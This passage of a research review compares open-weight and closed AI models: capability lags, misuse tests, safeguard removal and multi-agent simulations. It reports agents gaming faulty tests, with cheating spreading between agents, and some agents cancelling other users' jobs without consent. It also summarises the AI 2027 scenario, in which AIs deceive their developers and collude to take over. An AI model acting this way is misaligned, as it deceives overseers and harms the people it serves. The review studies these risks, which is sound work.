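| Repeats the leader's progress four months later | 4 months | 8 |
| Doubles its own pace immediately | 2 months | 4 |

The measured lags look most like the middle row. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew only from three months to four, and its estimate of the gap in points from 7 to 8. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking has stayed about the same since July, while Raschka's figure for Moonshot's models fell from 95 to 64 days. Followers may be copying the leaders' new methods, or using AI to speed up their own research, since they can rent the same models the public can. If they are using AI this way, the feedback argument would apply to them too, but with weaker AI than the leaders have in private.

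METR's time horizons also suggest that the gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models' time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months would make the best closed model's horizon 2.3 times as long as the best open model's, compared with 1.74 times on Mozilla's older data.

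Mozilla also found that open models' horizon was doubling faster than closed models', every 3.9 months compared with every 5.5 months. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in about eleven months. METR's newer estimate of the doubling time is shorter than either, so the apparent catch-up may reflect the period Mozilla studied. The Mozilla and METR estimates use different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

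ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much METR's results depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the claim that a model can do a 27-hour task. Both METR studies rely heavily on tasks with clear right answers. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration since companies introduced reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

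The public evidence so far shows both leaders and followers speeding up, but it can't rule out that a company has begun to pull away with models it hasn't released. In that case, the lag in public scores might stay the same until the company chose to sell its better model, and it might reach a point where it no longer needed to sell it.

### How many developers are near the frontier

The number of developers counted as near the frontier depends on the cutoff. In Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026, OpenAI led with 159, followed by Google with 157, Anthropic with 156 and Meta with 155. Moonshot had 152, and Alibaba and Z.ai each had 150. A cutoff five points below the leader includes only four companies, all American, while a cutoff ten points below adds at least three Chinese ones. OpenAI's and Moonshot's margins of error overlap.

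Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which put Google 8 points behind, the same as the average gap between open and closed models in the spring. One release had moved a company with enormous resources from near the top to that distance, and its next release could move it back. A count of the leading companies on a single day is therefore a poor guide to who could lead a year later.

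Equal scores also don't give developers equal power, because the number of copies of a model a developer can run depends on its chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If both countries had equally good models and used all their chips to run them, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China. It could use the extra copies to serve more customers, defend more computers or do more AI research.

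Users with limited hardware also lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year of their release, but by then newer frontier models are better. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single server scores 10 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that runs on a single chip scores 23 points below.

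Open weights make it easier to get a good model but not the chips needed to run it. When the Chinese company Moonshot was preparing to release Kimi K3, Chan expected large hosting companies, such as the American company Databricks, to offer it to their own customers. The release would then be most useful to companies that already had the computing power to run the model. Bostrom predicted something similar when he argued that sharing ideas favours people who can buy chips.

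## Tests of misuse and safeguards in open-weight models

Researchers have tried to measure directly how much harm people could do with a model they can download, which the lag between open and closed models doesn't show. OpenAI tested one of its models before release by training it for dangerous uses, and a group in Massachusetts watched novices attempt laboratory work with and without AI. Others have looked for safeguards that still work after release, which is difficult because people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards with further training.

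### Marginal risk in six steps

An open model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step method based on this kind of comparison and applies all six steps to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
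|---|---|---|
| Name the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already had free tools | Photo editors and face-swapping software already existed |
| Defences without open models | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can remove images, but the software is widespread |
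| Evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Models adapted to imitate specific people, and several real cases of harm |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard for the models themselves, easier for websites that spread the images |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

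Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software flaws and considerable for fake images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they couldn't show either that open models had made the danger worse or that the danger was small.

How much a new open-weight model adds to the risk of misuse depends on the baseline. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of succeeding at some harmful task with the internet alone, 5% with the best existing open model and 6% with a new one. The new model adds four percentage points over the internet alone but only one over the older model. Once the new model's weights are public, 6% becomes the baseline for the next release.

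Closed models are a more complicated baseline because their developers can later withdraw an ability that an open release would make permanent. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model's safeguards work.

Their verdict on software flaws assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, an assumption that looks weaker now. In 2026 government evaluators set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The leading American models averaged 28.5. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone had directed it and given it network access. In The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*,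 AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models, even though they still trail the leading models.

### Training gpt-oss for harm

OpenAI had to estimate marginal risk in August 2025, before it released the gpt-oss models. Testing them only as released would have revealed little, because they refused dangerous requests and users could train that refusal away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the harmful versions.

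OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the test. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

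| Test | Harmful gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Mostly level or slightly ahead, clearly ahead on one test |
| Biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking competitions | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed every time without hints | Not compared |

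The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Most of the biology gains came from ending refusals and using web search. On the hacking tests, the model had never refused, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would risk detection on somebody else's live system.

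OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. The company then released the weights. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the dangerous biological capabilities already available to the public.

The comparison is biased in both directions. Only gpt-oss received the harmful training. The other open models could probably have scored higher with it, so the marginal risk of gpt-oss may have been smaller than it looked. But in biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the closed model. Real attackers would have had to get around o3's safeguards, so this made the existing risk look larger and the marginal risk of gpt-oss look smaller. The harmful version of gpt-oss was also not a true worst case, because the researchers had limited training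 data and gave the model fairly simple tools.

OpenAI was also judging its own product, and the result left later models little margin below the High capability level in biology. A month earlier, it had begun to treat its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in that area. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### A baseline that keeps rising

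Tests by the US government's CAISI show that baseline hacking ability rose quickly in 2025. CVE-Bench measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench tests models on problems from hacking competitions.

| Open-weight model | Released | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
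| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 50.5% | 40.0% |

On CVE-Bench, the record almost doubled in ten months, although no model raised it by as much as ten points. Each developer could truthfully have said that its release added only a little. On Cybench, gpt-oss raised the record among these models by 14 points. Wallace and colleagues compared its hacking ability only with o3's, so they had not checked for this increase. A release can therefore seem to add little only because its developer compared it with a stronger model.

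Wallace and colleagues recognised that a series of releases, none of them a clear leap, could push open models to High or beyond. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. For example, a developer could set in advance a capability limit above which it would not release weights, whatever was already public. This limit would prevent little harm if others kept releasing more capable models, so it would work best if all the main developers adopted it.

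### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safety training often hides a model's knowledge without erasing it, which is one reason further training can bring that knowledge back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and for some of them removed documents about biology with possible harmful uses from the training data. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In one version, a small AI model then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about one in twelve of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

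The researchers tested the models with questions about fairly harmless facts that serve as proxies for dangerous ones. The filtered models scored much lower on these questions than unfiltered ones but did as well on subjects outside biology. The filtering also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

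A filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody gave it a document containing the answer. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, reduced this problem. But no combination of defences held up when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not much for a determined attacker. They expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle, since the harmless stand-in data and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, which might stop an individual but not a government. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering alone.

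OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It filtered dangerous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. This may be because a model can learn most of a subject from half the usual text. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest that success depends on how developers filter. Developers often don't publish how much they removed, so outsiders can't easily compare results. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filtering than the small ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

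### Moonshot's cut in hacking ability

Filtering training data may be harder for hacking than for biology, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to repair. Moonshot tried filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, as fears grew that more autonomous AI would make hacking easier, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company removed cyberattack material from the training data before it released the weights. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

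The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Without the removal, it would have scored 57.5 points higher, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain in hacking ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was safer than the model Moonshot could have released, but much more dangerous than the one already public.

AISI's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind at network attacks also suggests that much of the ability remained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promoted the model's major advances in coding, and some of that skill is probably useful for hacking too.

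Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises Moonshot's frankness about the reduction but notes that outsiders could not check its figures until the weights came out. He says the model has the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the changes made in later training. If so, removing material from the later stage would have left the model with whatever it had already learned about hacking. Moonshot's 81% figure also applies to the model as released, and doesn't show how much of the lost ability would return if an attacker trained it further.

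### Novices in a real laboratory

Written tests can't show whether AI helps people do practical work. OpenAI's gpt-oss study also assumed a skilled and wealthy attacker, whereas many people worry about AI giving dangerous skills to untrained people. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises developers for often leaving such assumptions unstated and wants them to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before testing.

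In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is often used in gene therapy.

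| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. AI seemed to help more with growing cells, but the difference was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, a larger share of people with AI than without it got through.

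When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have made no difference or more than doubled the chance of success. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence that AI gave no help.

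The models often made mistakes about genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because physical skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so such tests can greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner, which is a reason for caution about the biology scores in the gpt-oss study too. But the trial left out much of what a real attacker would need to do, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

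The models used in the trial are now old. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By January 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which had about the same general ability as GPT-5, and open models have improved a great deal since. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back, and people are also getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

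### Racing, power and loss of control

A model can add little to the risk of misuse and still narrow the gap between developers of advanced AI. The gpt-oss study did not measure how much rival developers learned from the weights, or whether the release put pressure on anyone to spend less time on safety. Measuring these effects would require tracking what competitors did after the release. Moonshot's hacking score has the same limitation, since a rival can learn how to build a better coding model from Kimi K3.1 Pro whether or not Kimi is good at attacks.

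The tests also don't measure who gains power. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights let more people decide what a model should and shouldn't do, and make the market for AI products more competitive. They doubt that open models will weaken the few companies that supply the chips. Their method estimates only the risks of misuse, so it can't show whether these benefits outweigh them.

Loss of control is a separate danger because it doesn't require a malicious user. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly left out scenarios in which AI takes over. OpenAI also tracks whether its models could improve themselves, but Wallace and colleagues did not test this because they thought gpt-oss was far from the High threshold and would remain so after a little extra training. They measured how well the model could carry out harmful tasks, not whether it might pursue a goal nobody had given it.

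Data filtering may not help much with such goals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as using abusive language or agreeing to harmful requests. If deceiving people is also a general tendency, removing documents about deception might not prevent it. Open weights let independent researchers look for such tendencies. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that companies that build products on an open model inherit its flaws. These could include an ability to get round monitoring.

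### Unsolved problems with safeguards

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing models after tampering, releasing them in stages and tracing them afterwards. With enough data and further training, people can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult and expensive.

Safeguards are hard to test because one that survives every attack its designers try may fail against an attack they didn't think of. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that today's tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Bengio and colleagues say nobody knows how well technical safeguards prevent real-world misuse of open models, and they consider this a key gap in the evidence.

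Developers may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. Filters have to work across many languages and on images as well as text. Casper and colleagues ask whether a model could still work out something dangerous by combining harmless facts that passed the filter.

Releasing a model in stages lets the developer notice misuse and change its plans while it still controls the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service for less than two weeks before releasing the weights, which left little time to learn from how people used it. A longer wait might reveal more, but only about how people use the model while the developer can monitor them and close their accounts.

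Researchers can't easily find out how people use an open-weight model after its release. People download gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone, and they can modify it, combine it with other software and publish the result under another name. People have already trained versions of thousands of open text models to ignore their safeguards. Casper and colleagues want better methods for tracing such versions back to the original model and studying their effects. Until these methods exist, developers will have to estimate the marginal risk of each new release while knowing little about how people used the last one.

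## Simulations with many AI agents and written scenarios

How several AIs would treat each other matters a great deal in arguments about a multipolar world, but tests of one model at a time can't show this. Researchers have begun to study it with AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by writing files, running code and sending messages. They have put agents in teams, made them share scarce resources and cast them as rival heads of state. Forecasters have explored the same question by writing detailed scenarios.

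### How cheating spreads

One hope for a world of many AIs is that they would catch each other's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents in total, on whether agents resist a colleague's cheating or copy it. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

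Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their colleagues' work. Among those who saw a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated, largely because their instructions mentioned that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected work cheated too. The test was faulty, and the record contained code that passed it, which no honest agent could write. Warnings worked better before the cheat had been accepted into the record. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not yet been accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

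Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in every network. After three rounds, the share of agents cheating reached 30% where honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings. But no agents cheated when the networks worked on a different programming problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

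About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Every OpenAI model became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. This gives some support for having several developers, since models from different companies may not all copy the same bad example. However, Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the same developer's models won't necessarily be the honest ones every time.

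### Teams with nobody in charge

Agents can also do harm while each one sticks to its own task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, one project manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them, which would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both targets and had to choose between safety and savings.

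With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from that of one agent, or even from how the same team did on another task.

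In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing sick patients or try to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to act when others could act instead. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on sepsis, but a smaller share on the recommender. Peer review and group chats didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with one agent who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change anyone's work.

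A multipolar world has no such agent. But Srinivasan's agents, unlike rivals, shared a goal and an employer. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) came closer to rivalry by having each agent work for a different person. They used 77 scenarios in four settings where people had to share something scarce. In each, they compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents that each served one person and could message the others. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

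| Setting | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 or 8 |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes made in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 97% |
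| Clinic appointments | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The teams' agents almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with a rule that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, and this fixed most of them.

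Larger groups did worse at sharing the computing budget. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value overall but left the people whose jobs the agents cancelled worse off.

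The remedies did not always require a leader. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they all knew which changes mattered most. In the clinic, a few shared instructions were enough for the teams to outperform the single agent. Common rules can therefore replace a central authority in some settings, but the researchers wrote the rules into every agent's instructions, whereas rival governments would have to agree on them and check that everyone followed them.

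The comparison also favours the single agent, because the researchers told it to serve everybody. A company or government that controlled the only advanced AI might tell it to serve only its controller's interests. *Worse Together* is therefore evidence that one decision-maker can coordinate better than several, but it doesn't address the political problem of whose interests that decision-maker would serve.

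### Whether different models make the same mistakes

AIs can check one another only if they have different flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models built on the same base design. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even with models from other companies, so models' mistakes may become more alike as they improve.

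Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra opinions. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent ones. Using different companies' models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. At a correlation of 0.78, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

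These figures may exaggerate how far models share flaws. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models will agree more than chance predicts if some questions are harder for all of them. Forecasts have a similar problem, because when something very unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for difficulty by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answer to each question. They also measured how differently 38 models write, based on how much two answers shrink when compressed together. Models that wrote more differently shared somewhat fewer mistakes. Deciding by majority vote, groups of five models chosen for these differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally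 capable groups. Choosing varied models therefore helps a little, but Tieman and Markou found few large differences, even though the models came from 20 providers. Exam questions are also an uncertain guide to whether two AIs would share a dangerous goal.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the opposing leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do without knowing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

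In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or gestures. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of them the simulation had randomly replaced the model's choice with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents.

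GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a time limit, using tactical nuclear weapons in all of them but in only 17% of its open-ended games. A state might feel similar pressure if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it would think it was running out of time to act. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure that the time limit alone caused the change.

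AIs advising on a single decision were much less warlike. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models asked to recommend what a real country should do in scenarios written by experts. In scenarios about how far to escalate a crisis, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. A newer version of Gemini recommended actual use most often, but in only 1.9% of answers.

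Part of the contrast comes from how many decisions each design gave the models. With a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision, a leader who made 20 independent decisions would use nuclear weapons at least once in a third of games. That is still well below the rates Payne found, so having an opponent to beat probably mattered too. Random variation may also explain some of the differences between Payne's models, since each played only a few games. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions.

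Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If they keep to this, AI would affect a crisis mainly through its advice, which leaders could reject.

### From simulated teams to rival powers

Most of these experiments used a few families of models, and a single group of researchers wrote the rules. Mistakes had no real consequences, such as a patient dying when a simulated hospital missed a case of sepsis. The agents faced no legal penalties, and they couldn't buy chips, copy themselves or take over a real factory. These omissions could bias the results in either direction. A company that might be sued would probably check its agents' work more carefully than the simulated programmers did, while a government in real danger might take risks that a model playing a game would not.

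The studies of cheating and responsibility apply as much to a unipolar world as to a multipolar one. A single dominant developer might run millions of agents, which could copy each other's cheats or all assume that another agent was checking for safety. These results are mainly about what could go wrong inside each power. The experiments by Payne and by Paliskara and colleagues are more relevant to relations between powers, because their agents served different interests.

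Competition could spread the use of AI teams before anyone has learned how to manage them. Anthropic found in earlier research that teams of agents came up with more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents. That effectiveness gives a company under competitive pressure a reason to use teams despite the ethical problems. Longer and more realistic experiments would help, but they are expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios from *Worse Together* once each with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

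### *AI 2027* and its two endings

Scenario writers can include the governments, laws and years of events that experiments leave out, but they must invent how everyone behaves. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors imagine an American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over more and more of its research while a Chinese rival stays only a few months behind. OpenBrain's researchers discover that their newest AI has been lying to them about safety research that might expose its real goals, and the news leaks. A small group of company leaders and officials must decide whether to slow down, knowing they could lose their lead over China and much of their own power.

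In the "race" ending, they continue, and the United States and China build up vast arsenals of AI weapons. Their AIs then negotiate a peace agreement that secretly serves the AIs' own goals. In 2030, a new AI that the two AIs created together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. As in Critch's production web, rivals settle their differences at humanity's expense, so having two competing powers does not protect people.

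In the "slowdown" ending, the group agrees to pause under public pressure. Outside experts help examine the deceptive AI, and OpenBrain replaces it with safer models that are easier to understand. To protect the American lead, the government gives OpenBrain other American companies' computing power. Countries eventually join a federal world government. OpenBrain can be careful because it has a larger lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, but it gets that lead by taking over its domestic rivals' resources. Neither ending leaves several independent powers in place.

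The authors have since changed their forecasts more than once. In the story, AI takes over coding in 2027. They now forecast when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median estimate for this point was late 2029 until AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. The project's next quarterly update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. These revisions concern how fast AI will improve, not whether governments would react to a rival as they do in the story.

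### What an invented story can support

*AI 2027* starts from the present and repeatedly predicts what would happen next. It also draws on trends, expert advice and war games, in which people play governments or companies and respond to each other's moves. A war game can reveal a reaction that its organisers hadn't considered, such as the sabotage that players commonly chose in exercises about mutual assured AI malfunction. But the organisers decide who plays and what information they get, and the players know that losing will do them no real harm.

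Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario depends on ten developments in a row, and each has an 80% chance of following the last, the whole sequence has only an 11% chance. The ending may be more likely than that, because other routes could lead to it. But writing several routes to the same ending doesn't make it likely if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption.

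Scenarios are useful for showing which assumptions an outcome depends on, and people can then check some of them. The premise that a Chinese developer would be a few months behind the American leaders was reasonable, given how closely Chinese models have since followed them. But people can't use test scores to check whether officials would keep racing after learning that their AI had lied to them.

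Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his colleagues have proposed a plan under which several developers would remain. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies in several countries would then move towards superintelligence slowly, perhaps over a decade instead of a single year. *AI 2027* was a forecast, whereas this plan is a recommendation. It describes how several powers could develop AI side by side if governments made such a deal and could detect cheating, but it is not evidence that they would agree to one.

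## The record of disclosure, outside scrutiny and incidents

A negotiated slowdown would work only if each government could find out what the other's AI companies were doing. Outsiders now learn about these companies from what they publish, from independent tests, and from accidents and misuse that become public. Open and closed developers leave very different evidence, so we can't tell which approach is safer just by counting incidents.

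### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data and how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, scored in the middle.

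These averages may overstate how much more secretive companies have become. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators, made several old ones harder to meet, and scored some companies for the first time. Scores also depend on how much companies cooperate. In 2024, companies gave the researchers previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 indicators. For the 2025 index, only seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers wrote the rest. The companies that submitted nothing included Anthropic, as well as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all release open weights.

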